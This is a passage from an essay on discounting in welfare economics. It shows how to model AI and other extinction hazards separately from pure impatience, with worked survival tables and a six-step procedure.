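Uncertainty about the hazard has a related effect. Suppose there is an even chance that the hazard is 0.2% a year or zero. The average is 0.1%, but the probability of surviving t years is

S(t) = 0.5 × exp(−0.002t) + 0.5

The table compares this with a hazard known to be 0.1% (own arithmetic).

| Years from now | Survival with the uncertain hazard | Effective yearly hazard at that date | Survival at a known 0.1% |
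|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.100% | 100% |
| 100 | 90.9% | 0.090% | 90.5% |
| 500 | 68.4% | 0.054% | 60.7% |
| 1,000 | 56.8% | 0.024% | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 50.0% | almost zero | 0.005% |

The effective hazard falls over time even though neither possible hazard changes. Humanity is more likely to survive 1,000 years if the hazard is zero, so surviving that long is evidence that the hazard is zero. Given that survival, the probability that the hazard is 0.2% drops from 50% to 12%.

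Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that a planner who is uncertain about the right discount rate should average the discount factors instead of the rates. The average then depends more and more on the lowest possible rate as time passes. This argument has a well-known difficulty when the uncertainty is about interest rates. Gollier showed in 2004 that if one compares the future values of projects instead of their present values, the effective rate rises towards the highest possible rate. Most economists who joined the debate still accepted something like Weitzman's conclusion. The difficulty hardly arises for extinction, because exp(−ht) is the probability of surviving to time t at a hazard rate h, and averaging it over the possible hazard rates gives the overall chance of survival.

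Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on AI and the long-term future, thinks extinction risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives that long. His reasons are that AI could help enforce treaties, cheap detection could stop engineered diseases, and settlements in space could protect humanity from local disasters. He puts the chance of reaching such a state above 50% and believes Toby Ord does too. Leaving aside some exotic possibilities, he estimates the remaining risk at about one in a million per century.

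If half the probability in the table went to Shulman's figure instead of to zero, a perfectly patient planner would expect humanity to last about 50 million years, compared with 1,000 years at a known hazard of 0.1%. With 1% impatience, the future would be worth 91.7 years, compared with 90.9 at the known hazard (own arithmetic). Replacing a constant hazard with an uncertain one can therefore greatly change how a patient planner values the future while barely affecting an impatient planner's valuation.

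It is hard to know how far to trust such a safe state. If dangerous AI systems kept extinction risk at 1% per century, humanity could expect about 10,000 more years.

### A procedure for separating them

Growiec and Prettner's welfare formula already has separate places for extinction risk and impatience:

∫ exp(−ρt) × S(t) × u(t) dt

A modeller can put all extinction risk into the survival probability, S(t), and use ρ for impatience alone. The steps below do this for the running example, in which the modeller has borrowed Stern's 0.1% and wants to add AI risk.

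1. List the reasons for discounting. Here they are extinction caused by AI, extinction from other causes, and any impatience. Individual deaths drop out because the planner assumes a constant population.
2. Put each hazard in one place. The borrowed 0.1% leaves the pure rate, and its two parts, 0.06% for AI and 0.04% for everything else, go into S(t). If the modeller has a better estimate of AI risk, it replaces the 0.06%.
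3. Tie each hazard to the options it affects. The 0.04% applies with or without AI, and the AI hazard applies only if society adopts AI. Any AI danger that would remain after a refusal belongs in both options.
4. Let the hazards vary over time. Suppose the AI hazard is 0.15% a year for thirty years and then ends, while the other hazard stays constant.
5. State how much impatience remains. Stern allows none, so ρ is zero. Someone who wants 1% can enter it here, provided that it really is impatience.
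6. Set the AI risk to zero and run the model again, as in the earlier test for overlap. Nothing should then justify changing ρ or the other hazard.

With one unit of welfare a year, the future is worth 2,500 units without AI and about 2,391 with it, so AI has to raise welfare by 4.6% to be worth adopting. When the AI hazard was permanent, the required gain was 150%, or 60% with the double count. If the modeller makes the hazard temporary but leaves the whole 0.1% in the pure rate, the required gain is 4.5%, almost the same as the correct 4.6% (own arithmetic).

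The double count barely affects the adoption decision here because a brief danger acts like a one-off risk, which a constant percentage gain in welfare offsets at any discount rate. It matters much more for decisions about safety spending, because removing the AI hazard is worth 109 years of welfare in the separated model and only 43 with the double count. The mistake is therefore worth correcting even when the headline result hardly changes, since it can be serious in another use of the same model.

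Step 4 has the largest effect on the adoption decision. The precise timing of the danger matters little, since spreading it evenly over 75 years instead of thirty again gives 4.5%. Whether the hazard ever ends matters more. If it is equally likely to end after thirty years or continue for ever at 0.06%, the future with AI is worth about 1,695 units, the average of the two cases, and AI must raise welfare by 47% (own arithmetic).

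### If patience makes welfare infinite

Without impatience, welfare may be infinite, as in some of the earlier examples. A modeller can separate the two reasons for discounting and still include impatience, for example by keeping ρ at 1% and putting all extinction risk in S(t). But the modeller can then no longer rely on an allowance for extinction inside the pure rate to keep total welfare finite without explanation.

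An explicit hazard doesn't always do the same. In the example with even odds of a zero hazard, the chance of survival never falls below 50%, so a perfectly patient planner expects infinite welfare. Cropper found that without impatience, her mineral problem has no solution if the stock's size is known, but may have one if it is uncertain. In one of her uncertain cases, the chance of running out per unit extracted is constant and utility is, for example, the square root of consumption. Halving the extraction rate then always raises expected welfare by 41% (own arithmetic), so there is no best plan.

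One remedy is to assume that some hazard always remains, as Stern does and as the running example does with its 0.04%. The total is then finite but depends heavily on a number that nobody can measure. Weitzman complained of this problem when writing about climate policy. In *Tail-Hedge Discounting and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2013), he suggests that one could defend "almost any answer" over such long periods by choosing a suitable discount rate.

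A model can also stop counting future welfare at a set date. Méjean and colleagues warn that stopping too early can wrongly favour business as usual, because it leaves out the long-term benefits of climate policy. They recommend a horizon of at least 10,000 years for their model, by which time humanity has almost certainly died out. If the extinction hazard may be zero, no date is late enough to make extinction almost certain, and the chosen date largely determines total welfare.

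Aversion to catastrophe would also keep welfare finite, but with the drawback described earlier, near indifference to extinction after a long history.

Two infinite totals can sometimes still be compared. The planner adds up welfare to some date under each option and prefers the option that stays ahead as the date moves further away. In the earlier case of a one-off AI risk, with γ = 2, growth of 10% instead of 2% and no other hazard, faster growth adds 40 units of welfare in total, while a 0.1% risk reduces expected welfare by about 0.007 units every year for ever. The losses overtake the gains after about 5,700 years (own arithmetic). The same happens eventually for any risk above zero, so the planner would refuse even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction. If AI instead removed a permanent hazard of 0.04%, only the future with AI would have infinite value, and the planner would accept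 any risk short of certain extinction.

Few people would accept either conclusion, which is a reason to keep a little impatience in the model. The modeller should label it as impatience and show results for several values. With the uncertain hazard in the table, impatience of 0.1% makes the future worth about 670 years of welfare, and 0.01% makes it worth about 5,200 (own arithmetic). Reporting both figures shows readers that the answer depends on an ethical choice.
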